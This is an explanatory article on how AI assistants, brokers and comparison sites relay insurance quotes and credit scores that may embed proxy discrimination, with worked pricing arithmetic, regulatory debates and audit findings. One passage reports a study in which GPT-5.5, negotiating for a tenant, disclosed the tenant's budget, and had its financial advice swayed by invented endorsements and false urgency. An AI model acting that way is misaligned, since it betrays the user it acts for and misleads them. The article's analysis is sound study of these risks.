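# What an agent owes when the insurance quotes or credit scores it passes on are discriminatory

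## How a biased score reaches a user through an agent

People who want car insurance or a loan often have an agent search for them. The agent may be a broker, a price comparison site or, since early 2026, an AI assistant. It takes down the details of the user, the person who will pay the premium or repay the loan, then asks one or more companies for a price and reports back. Insurers and lenders set these prices using scores, which a statistical model computes from a person's records to predict how much that person is likely to cost them. Some scores are biased against people because of their race, sex or age, often through a stand-in such as postcode. An agent that accurately reports a price based on a biased score may still share some responsibility for the discrimination, and it may owe the user a warning, a wider search or a different choice of companies.

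Suppose a driver asks an AI assistant for car insurance, and the assistant collects annual quotes from three insurers. The figures are invented.

| Insurer | Quote to the user | Quote to a driver with the same record from another ethnic group |
|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 780 |
| B | 950 | 950 |
| C | 1,010 | 1,010 |

Insurer A charges this user 120 more, about 15 per cent, because of their ethnicity, which is a protected characteristic, meaning a trait on which the law forbids certain kinds of unequal treatment. Whether a real gap like this counts as discrimination depends on how the insurer arrives at it, but in this example it does. A is still the cheapest of the three insurers for this user, and choosing B on principle would cost them another 50.

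The user's loss may be less than 120, because if A had to charge both drivers the same, it might set a price between 780 and 900. The assistant sees only the first column of prices, so it doesn't see the 780, which appears in someone else's search.

### From the user's data to the quote

The process starts with data from the user. The original ChatGPT app from Insurify, an American insurance comparison site, asked for location, vehicle, age, credit history, driving record and the cover wanted, but not ethnicity. Bell (2025), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in the Underwriting and Pricing of Insurance*, told New York legislators on behalf of the non-profit Consumer Reports that state laws forbid insurers to price by race, but that credit history can serve as a proxy for it. The user can change a few answers, such as the level of cover, but an address or a credit history is much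 harder to change. The agent sees the same answers and often passes them on itself, which gives it some influence over the offer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, found that the language model GPT-5.5, acting for a tenant in test negotiations over rent, disclosed the tenant's budget to the other side.

Neither the user nor the agent sees the next step. According to Bell, American car insurers buy data from credit reporting agencies, choose the variables they want and compute a secret insurance score, which differs from company to company. This is separate from the ordinary credit score, which consumers can pay to see. The scorer is the firm whose model produces a score, and the decision-maker is the firm that sets the terms or says yes or no. In Bell's account, the insurer is both, and the credit agency supplies the data. When a lender buys a finished credit score from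 outside, the roles are split between two firms. Users' one recourse at this stage is to check their credit reports for errors, which federal law allows, though Bell says many give up on getting mistakes corrected.

A driver's credit score can affect a car insurance quote more than their driving record. In a 2015 analysis of more than two billion price quotes, Consumer Reports found that New York drivers with a clean record and poor credit paid an average of $3,162 at the top insurers, while those with a drunk-driving conviction and excellent credit paid $2,573. These figures are old and come from an organisation that campaigns against credit scoring in insurance, but they show how much a quote can depend on a score the user never learns.

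The insurer's rating engine, the software that turns the score and other inputs into a premium, then produces the 900. The premium may reflect more than expected claims. Bell cites a joint investigation by Consumer Reports and the news site The Markup into a pricing algorithm proposed by the insurer Allstate. The algorithm seemed to calculate how much a customer would overpay before leaving. The insurer can see far more than any other party, because it can run its engine on any profile it likes and could quickly produce both the 900 and the 780. But unless it estimates its customers' ethnicity, it may not know that the gap between them is linked to ethnicity. Since 2024, New York's insurance regulator has told insurers not to use outside consumer data or AI systems in pricing unless a thorough assessment shows that the result does not discriminate unfairly.

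An AI assistant that fetches the quote does not calculate the price. Liberty Mutual's *App in ChatGPT allows users to get an accurate auto insurance quote* (2026) advertises that the American insurer's own rating engine computes the price shown in the chat. Any biases a language model may have picked up in training are a separate problem from the bias in A's quote, which would also be there if the user had phoned for it.

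A request for a quote can reach an insurer by several routes. An insurer can plug its rating engine into the assistant, as Liberty Mutual did, or a comparison site can sit in between. When Insurify's co-founder Giorgos Zacharia described its system in Insurance Journal's *Insurify’s Founders Discuss Evolution of Insurance Shopping With AI* (2026), the chat showed only estimated prices. Users who wanted full quotes went on to Insurify's website, which queries insurers directly through software links. By August, Insurify was returning live quotes inside the chat. When a comparison site is involved, the request passes through two agents with different information. The assistant may have a lot of information about one user, while the comparison site has less about that person but handles quotes for many others. If any intermediary could see both the 900 and the 780, it would therefore be the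 comparison site.

The third route needs no cooperation from the insurer. Meta's personal agent Muse, launched in September, can open a browser and fill out forms (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, Associated Press). Two weeks later Insurify blocked it, complaining that Muse showed users the price but left out limits, deductibles (the part of a claim the customer pays), discounts, eligibility and disclosures (Hemenway, 2026, *Online Insurance Marketplace Insurify Blocks Meta's Personal AI Agent Muse*). "A quote without its context is not a fair comparison," Zacharia said. Insurify earns its money when people buy through it, so it also had commercial reasons to object. Still, its complaint concerns a step the agent does control, which is how the quote is shown to the user. The agent cannot change the 900, but it decides what appears beside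 it. It could also add information, such as a note that A's price depends on a credit-based score.

### Which assistants fetch quotes, and who pays them

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to insurance apps on 9 February 2026, according to Bolivar's *Insurers race into ChatGPT while agent rules stay silent*. Insurify's was the first comparison app, and Tuio, a Spanish insurer, was the first company to offer personalised home insurance quotes in ChatGPT. Investors worried about human brokers, and shares in WTW, one of the largest, fell 12.1 per cent, their worst day since 2008, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Stock Shock*.

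Many of the services that followed give the user one insurer's price. Liberty Mutual's app started in seven states, with more than 40 planned by the end of the year, according to EMARKETER's *Liberty Mutual brings auto insurance quoting to ChatGPT*. Recamara (2026), in *Kin Insurance opens its quoting to ChatGPT agents*, reported that the home insurer Kin now lets ChatGPT request quotes on a homeowner's behalf. At the end of October, Simms (2026), in *Ageas claims UK motor insurer first on ChatGPT*, reported that Ageas offers car insurance quotes in ChatGPT under its Esure brand and says it is the first UK motor insurer to do so.

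Other services compare insurance quotes through ChatGPT. Insurify's *Real-Time Car Insurance Quotes, Now in ChatGPT* describes an upgrade that provides live quotes and covered 11 states at launch. The British site Go.Compare launched a ChatGPT app for car, van and home policies in May, according to FinTech Global's *Go.Compare launches insurance app on ChatGPT* (2026).

Several announcements in the first days of December were aimed at personal agents, which work on tasks over days or weeks instead of answering one question at a time. Visavadia (2026), in *MoneySuperMarket brings insurance price comparison to ChatGPT*, reported that the comparison site is bringing its service to "dots", OpenAI's personal agent. McGee (2026), in *Compare the Market launches AI agentic finance protocol*, described a rival's open standard for AI agents that shop for financial products. PYMNTS's *Insurers Let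 AI Agents Shop for Coverage on Their Own Terms* (2026) reported that the American marketplaces Insurify and The Zebra had opened to consumers' own agents.

There are fewer examples for loans. In April, NatWest, a British bank, launched a homebuying app in ChatGPT. According to EMARKETER, the app lets people estimate how much they could borrow and look up mortgage rates, then sends them to the bank. Users therefore get an estimate before the bank decides on their application.

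In a J.D. Power survey that Bolivar cites, 75 per cent of American car and home insurance customers had never used AI to get a quote. But Insurify says 5.7 per cent of its new customers in the first half of 2026 discovered it through ChatGPT and other AI conversations, up from 0.15 per cent a year before.

The seller often pays for the agent. Insurify earns a commission only if the user buys a policy based on its quotes. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps complete a sale, while most users pay nothing (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). OpenAI sells dots as part of its paid ChatGPT plans, so those users pay at least something. Bolivar writes that regulators have not said who should earn the commission when a chatbot produces the sale without a human insurance agent.

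In the example, if the seller, A, paid its agents 10 per cent of the premium, an agent would earn 90 on the sale to this user and 78 on the sale to the other driver. The extra 12 would come from the discriminatory surcharge, and the agent would not know it.

### Five degrees of involvement

"Fetching a quote" covers several activities, and the agent contributes more to some than to others. It contributes least when it only relays, passing on a quote, score or decision unchanged. For example, the user says "ask insurer A what it would charge me", and the agent reports the price of 900 and the terms. The single-insurer apps come close to this. One check is to compare two perfectly accurate agents on the same task. If they only relay, they will give the user the same answer.

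That stops being true once the agent chooses which providers to ask. With three insurers there are seven possible lists, from A alone to all three, and each accurately reports real prices. Four of the lists include A, which is always the cheapest. In the other three, the user never sees A and pays at least 950. Since all seven lists are accurate, the agent or its designer needs some other basis for choosing between them. Insurify's plugin returns quotes from "a selection" of more than 120 partner insurers. Osmonbekov observes that Muse likewise gives Meta more influence over which sellers people come across. The agent does not always control the selection, because an insurer or marketplace can shut an agent out, as Insurify did. An agent that shows only A because B has blocked it has not chosen A in the way that an agent with access to all three has.

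Ranking adds a decision about order, which requires a criterion such as annual price, monthly payment, breadth of cover, customer reviews, or the agent's own commission. Sorting by annual price puts A first and C last. When a user names three insurers and asks for the cheapest first, the user seems to have made all the choices, leaving the agent little to do beyond relaying quotes and arithmetic. But that request is unusual. Insurify's own sample prompts include "help me compare car insurance quotes", which specifies neither the insurers nor the criterion. The agent then chooses both, and its default order helps or hurts A.

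A recommendation goes further because it gives the user a reason to act. "Take A, it is the best deal" may be sound financial advice for this user, but it also endorses a discriminatory price. In the J.D. Power figures, 37 per cent of customers who used AI to research their cover changed their policy because of what it told them. The advice can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to the insurer's scores. In financial-advice tests, Huang and colleagues changed GPT-5.5's recommendations by feeding it invented endorsements and false urgency.

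Most of the insurance apps don't complete the purchase. Liberty Mutual sends the user to its own website to finish, and Insurify sends them to the insurer's site or to its own agency. This is changing, though. PYMNTS reports that Buddy, another insurance service, supports quoting, payment and binding (the step that puts a policy into force) through AI agents in early access. How much of the decision stays with the user depends on the set-up. In one example in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the assistant spots a price drop on a television and starts a refund request only once the user approves. A user who sees all three quotes and approves A chooses it without knowing about the 780. If the user told the agent in advance to buy whatever is cheapest, the agent pays A 900 without the user having looked at A at all.

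## What makes a score or price discriminatory

A gap like the one between insurer A's quotes of 900 and 780 can arise in several ways. Someone at A may have put ethnicity into the formula, or deliberately picked a stand-in for it. Postcode may be standing in for ethnicity in A's model without anyone having noticed. Or one of the drivers may live where more cars crash, in which case the gap would exist even if everyone in the city had the same ethnicity. Lawyers and actuaries have names for these cases but disagree about which are wrong.

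### Three kinds of discrimination

Disparate treatment, which European law calls direct discrimination, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. An insurer that turns away applicants of one race is a clear case. Life insurance priced by sex is a harder one. Insurers used to charge women less because women live longer on average and so pay premiums for more years. In its 2011 *Test-Achats* judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the exception that had allowed this (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, *AI, insurance, discrimination and unfair differentiation*, 2024). So a price can be accurate and set without hostility and still be disparate treatment, because it depends on the protected characteristic itself.

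A score or price can be discriminatory even if the protected trait isn't in the formula. After American laws banned racial discrimination in the mid-twentieth century, many banks and insurers stopped considering race openly and instead refused to serve mostly Black neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining. The law professors Prince and Schwarcz (2020) class this as disparate treatment in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, because the firms chose the areas by the race of their residents.

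A neutral rule has a disparate impact if it burdens a protected group more than others without sufficient justification, regardless of anyone's motives. Roughly, the rule is justified only if it serves a genuine business need and no less harmful rule would serve that need equally well.

Robert Gordon of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, an insurers' trade body, gave regulators a difficult example in 2024, as InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators debate need for proxy discrimination protections in insurance* reports. Insurers charge young drivers more because they have more accidents, and worse ones. In California, these higher prices fall disproportionately on Hispanic drivers. Gordon thinks the practice makes sense because age strongly predicts how people drive. But if a device in the car can record how hard a young driver brakes, the insurer may no longer need to use age, and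 the surcharge may no longer be justified.

Prince and Schwarcz define proxy discrimination as the use of a neutral trait whose predictive value comes at least partly from standing in for a protected one. This is narrower than the common usage, in which any neutral variable that correlates with race is a proxy for it. They illustrate the difference with a hypothetical life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to genetic tests for BRCA variants, which predict breast and ovarian cancer. Membership predicts claims because many members have a family history of these cancers, so the model is proxy discriminating by genetic risk.

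The surcharge also falls mainly on Black applicants, but Prince and Schwarcz would probably not call it proxy discrimination by race, because race isn't why membership of the group predicts claims. Their test is to add the suspected trait to the model and check whether membership still predicts claims. It should stop doing so once the model includes each applicant's genetic risk. If the model includes race instead, membership should predict claims as well as before, assuming that factors such as income and access to healthcare explain any racial gap in life expectancy. The surcharge is therefore proxy discrimination with respect to genetic risk but only disparate impact with respect to race.

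The categories overlap. Deliberate proxy discrimination, such as redlining, is also disparate treatment. Unintentional proxy discrimination is a special case of disparate impact, which American insurance law mostly does not recognise as a ground for complaint.

### Why a model rebuilds a trait it never sees

Prince and Schwarcz argue that, with machine learning, deleting race or sex from the data is often not enough to obey a ban on using it. The software tests huge numbers of combinations of inputs on records of past customers whose claims the insurer already knows, and keeps whatever predicts claims, with no theory of why it does. If the forbidden trait carries information about claims that nothing else in the data carries directly, anything correlated with the trait improves the predictions, so training gives it weight. This can happen without the programmers intending it or knowing about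 it.

If the insurer also deletes the obvious stand-ins, the model relies more on less obvious ones. A model without genetic test results or family history could still infer genetic risk from television habits, spending and location data, and its estimates improve as the insurer buys more data.

Prince and Schwarcz call this outcome inevitable only where no permitted data can capture the trait's predictive power more directly. The gene for Huntington's disease is the clearest case. It causes the disease and nothing else predicts it as well, so stand-ins for the gene, such as visits to a support group's website, will always improve a life insurer's model. Sex in car insurance is less clear-cut. Young women tend to drive more carefully than young men, and carefulness is hard to measure, so sex remains a useful predictor until tracking devices supply better data. Similarly, an employer may need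 tall workers but have no data on height. Its model may infer sex from Netflix viewing and height from sex, but would stop if applicants stated their height.

Ethnicity does not make anyone a worse driver. If it predicts car insurance claims, it does so because it correlates with something else, such as traffic density or annual mileage. An insurer that measures those factors well gains less from using ethnicity as a proxy for them. Collecting more data about drivers can therefore reduce this kind of discrimination, although it can also make ethnicity easier to infer.

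Prince and Schwarcz think that pricing insurance by credit almost certainly burdens poorer and minority customers more, but whether it is also proxy discrimination depends on why credit predicts claims. People with low incomes may be more likely to claim for small losses, in which case credit is partly a proxy for income. Or people with poor credit may be less careful in general, which Prince and Schwarcz think much of the evidence suggests. They also cite a study, co-written by Schwarcz, in which one insurer's credit-based scores did not act as a proxy for income. Consumer Reports found that poor credit could cost a New York driver more than a drunk-driving conviction, which shows how much credit affects the price but not why it predicts claims.

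### The arithmetic of a proxy

Take two groups of drivers, 0 and 1. Let m(x,d) be the expected claims cost of a driver with neutral traits x, such as postcode and type of car, who belongs to group d. Let P(d|x) be the share of drivers with traits x who belong to group d. An insurer that ignores the group, but otherwise predicts as well as it can, charges the average cost of everyone with the same neutral traits:

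price(x) = m(x,0) × P(0|x) + m(x,1) × P(1|x)

With more groups, the price is the sum over d of m(x,d)P(d|x). The insurer no longer asks about the group, but each group's share of similar customers still affects the price.

Suppose a driver in group 0 costs 400 a year in claims and a driver in group 1 costs 600, whatever the postcode. Group 1 makes up 80 per cent of postcode P and 20 per cent of postcode Q. The price in P is then 0.2 × 400 + 0.8 × 600 = 560, and in Q it is 0.8 × 400 + 0.2 × 600 = 440. Living in P does not raise a driver's claims, but drivers there pay 120 more than drivers in Q, a difference equal to the gap between insurer A's two quotes.

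Lindholm, Richman, Tsanakas and Wüthrich (2022) proposed a "discrimination-free price", which *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination* (Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu, 2026) restates. This price keeps m(x,d) but replaces P(d|x) with a weight that does not depend on x. A natural choice is each group's share of all the insurer's customers. If P and Q have the same number of drivers, both weights are one half, and the price is 0.5 × 400 + 0.5 × 600 = 500 in both postcodes.

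| Driver | Expected cost | Price that ignores the group | Discrimination-free price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, postcode P | 400 | 560 | 500 |
| Group 1, postcode P | 600 | 560 | 500 |
| Group 0, postcode Q | 400 | 440 | 500 |
| Group 1, postcode Q | 600 | 440 | 500 |

Proxy discrimination against group 1 also harms group 0 drivers who live in P. They are the worst off under the price that ignores the group, paying 160 more than they cost to insure. The discrimination-free price is meant to protect group 1, but group 1 drivers in Q pay 60 more under it. Group 1 still gains on average, because its members pay 536 under the price that ignores the group, against 464 for group 0, and the discrimination-free price closes that gap of 72.

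A proxy effect arises only if the postcode helps predict a driver's group and the groups differ in cost among drivers who share a postcode. In this example, the effect is the difference in the group's share of drivers between the two postcodes multiplied by the difference in cost between the groups, or (0.8 − 0.2) × (600 − 400) = 120. If either difference were zero, deleting the trait from the data would be enough to prevent the effect.

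If P also has heavy traffic that raises everyone's costs there by 100, the price that ignores the group becomes 660 in P and stays at 440 in Q, a gap of 220. The discrimination-free price is 600 in P and 500 in Q. It keeps the 100 difference due to traffic and removes the 120 due to the make-up of the neighbourhood. Group 1 still pays more on average, 580 against 520, because more of its members live in P. This difference of 60 falls under disparate impact and may or may not be justified, but it is not proxy discrimination in Prince and Schwarcz's sense.

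The name "discrimination-free" therefore overstates what the price achieves, since it leaves some disparities in place. Calculating the price also requires data that many insurers lack. To estimate m(x,d), an insurer has to know which group each past customer belongs to, although it does not need to ask new customers because the finished formula uses only x. An insurer that has never recorded or estimated ethnicity cannot make this correction or find out whether it needs to.

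### How large the effect is in real portfolios

In *A Scalable Toolbox for Exposing Indirect Discrimination in Insurance Rates* (Casualty Actuarial Society, 2026), Côté, Côté and Charpentier applied these ideas to about 768,000 vehicles insured in Québec in 2016 and 2017. They treated a low credit score as the protected trait. They had no data on race, and chose credit because it correlates with race, sex and income. About 40 per cent of the sample counted as high credit risks.

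The researchers predicted the cost of damage claims from accidents in which the driver was at fault. This cost averaged about 190 Canadian dollars a year. They used 16 variables besides the credit score, covering the driver, the vehicle and the area. They calculated one set of prices with the credit score added, a second without it, and a third using the discrimination-free formula. The difference between a customer's price without the credit score and their discrimination-free price is the overcharge or discount that comes from proxies.

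Most customers would get a small discount, while a vulnerable minority could pay 15 to 30 per cent too much. The hardest-hit segment was drivers with less than three years' experience and no property insurance, about 1.6 per cent of the total. Their median overcharge was $70, or 13 per cent of their average losses of $540. As in the example with two postcodes, the overcharge was almost as large for people outside the disadvantaged group. Drivers in this segment with good credit paid on average $63 too much, compared with $69 for those with poor credit.

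The study also allows a rough check on the claim that deleting a trait achieves little. With the credit score in the model, high-risk customers paid on average about $117 more than the others. About $50 of that gap remained under the discrimination-free price, so the other $67 was due to credit itself. Without the credit score, proxies restored about $13 of the $67, or a fifth. Deleting the trait therefore removed most of its effect on the average gap, but a few people were still heavily overcharged. With thousands of variables instead of 16, an insurer's model would probably restore more of the effect.

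These are differences between prices that the researchers modelled. Québec insurers were openly using credit scores at the time, so the overcharges are what might have happened if a regulator had banned the score and done nothing else. Côté and colleagues also did not account for the statistical uncertainty in their benchmark prices.

Abootalebi and colleagues found much weaker effects for sex. Their measure splits a price difference into a direct part and a proxy part, using the function v(x,x′) = Σ_d m(x,d)P(d|x′), which combines the costs for one customer profile, x, with the group shares for another, x′. In the example with heavy traffic, v(Q,Q) is 440. Replacing Q's costs with P's raises it to 540, so the direct effect is 100. Replacing Q's group shares with P's as well raises it to 660, so the proxy effect is 120. For continuous variables such as age, the same split works with derivatives.

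They first tried this on a motor insurance dataset. Women's expected claims were about 33 per cent lower than men's when other factors were equal, so a good proxy for sex would have greatly improved a model's predictions. But even the best available predictor of sex, age, was a poor one, and the proxy effect was small. When the researchers simulated a link between age and sex that was ten times stronger, the proxy effect also grew about tenfold.

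The second dataset covered some 172,000 European policies with 11 anonymised rating factors. Women's expected claim frequency was 7.7 per cent higher than men's, and a model could predict a customer's sex only somewhat better than chance. Changing one factor at a time for 1,000 customers produced a median price change of 0.24 per cent of the average premium through the proxy route and 9.6 per cent through the direct route.

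One category in that dataset directly lowered expected claims, but it was also more common among women, so it raised the price slightly by acting as a proxy for sex. Because these effects were opposite, comparing only the average prices for men and women would have hidden the proxy effect.

Neither study measures discrimination by ethnicity; the evidence on that comes from audits of actual prices. The studies' results differ, as one would expect from the arithmetic, because in Québec credit risk strongly affected costs and the other variables predicted it well, whereas in the two datasets on sex at least one of those relationships was weak. An agent that knows only that an insurer uses postcodes or credit data therefore knows very little about how much proxy discrimination the insurer's quotes contain.

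### The actuarial defence

Many insurers and actuaries would say that a price is fair if it matches the customer's expected cost, a principle called actuarial fairness. The American Academy of Actuaries gave the example of blue cars in papers for a meeting of US state insurance regulators, published by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC, 2021). Under this principle, charging more for blue cars without evidence that they cost more to insure is unfair discrimination. If they do cost more, the higher price is actuarially fair, even if most people who buy blue cars belong to one protected group. The Academy uses a separate word, "unjust", for differences that society finds undesirable, and accepts that statistics can support some of them.

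Insurers have practical reasons to follow the principle. An insurer that charges too little for its customers' risks will eventually run out of money, and one that charges careful drivers too much will lose them. According to slides from NAIC (2024), insurers that fail to distinguish between risks attract high-risk customers, while low-risk customers may go without cover.

The postcode example without the traffic shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose one insurer adopts the discrimination-free price of 500 while a competitor keeps charging 560 in P and 440 in Q. Drivers in Q go to the competitor, which breaks even on them. Drivers in P all go to the first insurer, which collects 500 from each and pays out 560 on average, losing 60 per driver. This is a serious objection to one insurer acting alone, but a much weaker one to a rule that binds the whole market. Côté and colleagues likewise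 expect insurers to avoid other kinds of fairness unless regulators press them.

Taken as a moral argument, the defence makes it hard to explain why insurers may not charge by race. In the example, the prices that best match expected cost are 400 for group 0 and 600 for group 1. Anyone who thinks accuracy is enough to make a price fair should prefer those prices to 560 and 440, which are wrong for every driver. Hardly any insurer would now defend openly racial prices, so most must already accept that accuracy is not enough. In the NAIC papers, Birny Birnbaum of the Center for Economic Justice (CEJ), an American consumer group, argued that the law forbids pricing by race, whether or not it is accurate, because past discrimination still shapes people's circumstances.

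Prince and Schwarcz add that a ban on using a predictive trait aims to prevent certain outcomes. A law against genetic discrimination, for example, is meant to keep people from being charged more because of their genes. If an insurer's model infers the trait from shopping data, and the insurer charges them nearly what it would have charged using genetic data, the law has hardly helped them.

The data may also misstate the risk, for example if police stop some drivers more than others and the insurer counts traffic violations. And premiums contain more than expected costs. In Québec, Côté and colleagues compared a modified version of the insurer's prices with the discrimination-free benchmark and found the largest mark-ups among inexperienced drivers. These mark-ups may reflect commercial strategy, caps or new-customer discounts as well as risk. The actuarial defence justifies only the part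 of a price that tracks cost, so it doesn't extend to an algorithm that charges people more because they are unlikely to leave.

The defence works best for differences like the 100 in P that comes from traffic. Gordon said of higher car insurance prices in cities that "it's place, not race". Where that is true, the insurer is charging for something that costs it money whoever lives there. One can still object that people in P have little choice about the traffic. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius list a customer's lack of influence over the premium among the things that can make a price unfair, along with the use of seemingly irrelevant traits and the deepening of financial inequality. But those are complaints about charging people for risks they can't help, and they apply to white drivers on busy roads as well. Gordon's claim is false for the 120 that comes from the make-up of the neighbourhood.

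Côté and colleagues compare prices by how well they match costs, how free they are of proxy effects and how equal they are across groups. A price can do well on all three only if the protected trait is unrelated to everything else in the data. Giving both groups the same distribution of premiums, for instance, generally means openly using group membership to lower some people's prices and raise others'.

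### The dispute among US regulators

American insurance regulators have argued since 2020 about what "proxy discrimination" means. That July, a NAIC task force discussed draft principles under which users of AI should avoid it, as Hilton (2020) reported in *State Insurance Regulators Tangle Again On 'Proxy Discrimination'*. Doug Ommen, Iowa's insurance commissioner, worried about the effect on legitimate risk factors. He said that high blood pressure is linked to race but also to smoking, and that the premium does not cause the disparity. Birnbaum replied that insurers could keep using such variables to the extent that they predict the outcome, but not to the extent that they correlate with a protected class.

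The two men were partly addressing different questions. High blood pressure predicts illness in people of every race, so a discrimination-free price would still include a charge for it, much as it keeps the 100 for traffic. Birnbaum's rule comes close to describing that price in words. It doesn't settle whether the remaining disparity is acceptable, which is a question of disparate impact.

The principles that the NAIC adopted in 2020 refer to proxy discrimination. The next year, the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), a separate body of state lawmakers, wrote a much narrower definition of the term into its model law. NCOIL (2021) requires the "intentional substitution" of a neutral factor for race or another listed trait, for the purpose of discriminating. According to NCOIL's minutes, Representative Matt Lehman of Indiana argued that the word "proxy" already implies an intentional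 act. Under the model law, a rate based on such a substitution is unfair even if it is actuarially justified. But the definition doesn't cover unintentional proxy discrimination, which Prince and Schwarcz expect machine learning to produce.

At the end of 2021 a Casualty Actuarial Society presentation, included in the NAIC papers, compared five definitions of discrimination, from the NAIC, NCOIL, the CEJ, the insurers' association APCIA and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency. The last column here applies each definition to an insurer that charges 560 in P and 440 in Q because postcode predicted claims in its model. The insurer never thought about ethnicity.

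| Body | Is intent required? | Is the 560 proxy discrimination? |
|---|---|---|
| NCOIL | Yes | No |
| APCIA | Yes | No |
| CEJ | No | Yes |
| NAIC principles | No | Probably |
| FTC | Unclear | Yes, on a statistical reading |

Intent is hard to prove, as the presentation pointed out, and requiring it may discourage insurers from testing their models for discrimination. Prince and Schwarcz would treat discrimination by an AI system as intentional if someone at the firm knows about it and keeps using the system. Under that rule, an insurer that never tests its model would be safer than one that tests it, finds a problem and is slow to act.

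The NAIC's 2023 bulletin on insurers' use of AI left out proxy discrimination. In InsuranceNewsNet's *Switching Sides*, Birnbaum recalled Maryland's commissioner, Kathleen Birrane, saying that tackling the subject would have killed the whole effort. InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'* reports that the trade association for mutual insurers objected to the word "bias" at the last minute because it would encourage testing that went beyond existing law.

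In August 2024 Ommen asked why regulators needed the term at all if they could debate disparate impact directly. Peter Kochenburger, a law professor who represents consumers at the NAIC, replied by asking why insurance customers should not have the same disparate impact protection as bank customers. His reply defended disparate impact, which Ommen had said he was willing to debate, but did not explain why a separate term was needed. A better answer is that the two terms refer to different amounts of money. With the traffic included, 120 of the difference between P and Q exists only because of who lives in each place, and an insurer could remove it without ignoring any real difference between the roads.

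The NAIC disbanded its committee on race and insurance later that year and passed its work to other committees. The NAIC's *Race and Insurance*, updated in June 2026, describes unfair discrimination as the use of factors that "are not actuarially justified and are socially or legally unacceptable". Taken literally, this definition covers only factors with both faults. A postcode that predicts claims only because of who lives there has some statistical justification, so the definition does not settle whether insurer A has done anything wrong.

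## What audits of insurance and credit prices have found

Researchers can't see real insurers' formulas, so they use prices to test whether those insurers price like insurer A. Some submit pairs of applications that differ in one answer and compare the quotes. Others compare what insurers charge drivers in different neighbourhoods with what those drivers cost to insure. Insurers nearly always reply that the researchers missed some real difference in risk. This objection is weak against the paired applications but often serious against the neighbourhood comparisons.

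### Changing one answer on the form

A paired test compares the results for two applications that differ only in a signal of a protected characteristic. For *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance* (2021), Fabris, Mishler and colleagues ran paired tests in July 2020 on a popular Italian comparison site, which asked for gender and place of birth before showing any price. EU law bars insurers from using gender directly, and in 2014 Italy's insurance regulator asked them to stop using country of birth.

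The researchers invented 2,160 drivers, combining two genders and six birthplaces with various ages, cities, cars, mileages and claims records. They collected 19,608 quotes from nine insurers. They also repeated some searches unchanged to see how much prices varied by chance.

Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues repeated the audit in January 2024 with 7,680 searches and two new foreign birthplaces (*Testing software for non-discrimination*, 2025). The table gives the median difference in the cheapest annual quote.

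| Change to the application | July 2020 | January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Born in Rome, not Milan | €10 | €8 |
| Born in Naples, not Milan | €27 | €29 |
| Born in Romania, not Milan | €17 | not tested |
| Born in Ghana, not Milan | €57 | not tested |
| Born in Laos, not Milan | €56 | not tested |
| Born in Morocco, not Milan | not tested | €125 |
| Born in China, not Milan | not tested | €103 |
| Woman, not man | €0 | €0 |
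| No change | €0 | €0 |

Price differences varied widely around the medians. In 2024, about one Moroccan-born profile in twenty got a cheapest quote at least €255 lower than that of an otherwise identical Milan-born profile, while another one in twenty got one at least €539 higher. In 2020, changing a profile's gender affected prices but didn't consistently favour men or women. When Fabris and colleagues averaged the five cheapest quotes, only 39 per cent of male-female pairs came within €5 of each other, compared with 89 per cent of identical searches.

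Unmeasured risk can't explain these gaps, because the drivers are fictional and the insurer received identical answers about both except for one. An insurer can still argue that birthplace itself predicts claims. When Italy's anti-discrimination office investigated the practice around 2012, one company said it used birthplace as a stand-in for the country where a driver had learned to drive. Fabris and colleagues could check that argument at one insurer, whose website also had a question about when the driver had arrived in Italy. Their driver had arrived two years before getting a licence, but the insurer still typically charged €213 more if the driver was born in Ghana or Laos rather than Milan.

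Only 69 citizens of Laos lived in Italy at the time, so the insurer is very unlikely to have based the Laos surcharge on its claims records. Four of the nine insurers on the comparison site seemed to use neither birthplace nor gender, which makes it hard to claim that insurers need to use either.

Some of the differences came from which insurers appeared in a driver's results. Fabris and colleagues looked at the 5 per cent of male-female pairs in which the woman's cheapest quote compared worst with the man's. In 84 per cent of these, the man's cheapest insurer was missing from the woman's results. Age had a more regular effect on the number of quotes, with 18-year-olds seeing 7.1 on average and 32-year-olds 9.8. An agent can therefore relay every quote it receives and still give its user a worse list than someone else would get.

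Both audits used a single comparison site and a grid of invented drivers who don't represent the Italian public, so their results can't be used to estimate how much real drivers overpay. They do show that birthplace still affected prices in early 2024, nearly ten years after the regulator's request.

Researchers have tried the same method with names, since British and Irish forms don't ask where a driver's family comes from. For *Pricing risk*, Byrne gathered nearly 40,000 quotes from ten Irish insurers, using names typical of different ethnic groups. Drivers in the same place got much the same quotes whatever their name or gender. Byrne reports that the British charity Citizens Advice had found the same for names. In both countries, though, quotes were higher on average in areas with larger non-white populations.

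Paired tests work badly for addresses, because changing the postcode on an application changes not only the neighbours but also the traffic, the crime rate and the local roads. Rondina and colleagues found a median price gap of €147 between living in Naples and living in Milan, and pointed out that Milan had more accidents and a higher death rate on its roads. Neither figure measures what accidents cost insurers, so researchers need claims data to find out whether the price for an area is too high.

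### American neighbourhoods with similar claims

A 1998 study of Missouri found no evidence of racial discrimination in car insurance, but a 2007 study of Los Angeles found that premiums rose with the share of Black and poor residents even after allowing for risk. In April 2017 the news organisation ProPublica and Consumer Reports published a larger study of whether insurers charged more in minority neighbourhoods than in white ones with similar claims.

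ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* describes how journalists bought quotes for one standard driver, a 30-year-old teacher with a clean record and excellent credit, in every available postcode of four states. They compared her premium for liability cover, which pays for injury and damage to others, with the average payout per car across all insurers in that postcode.

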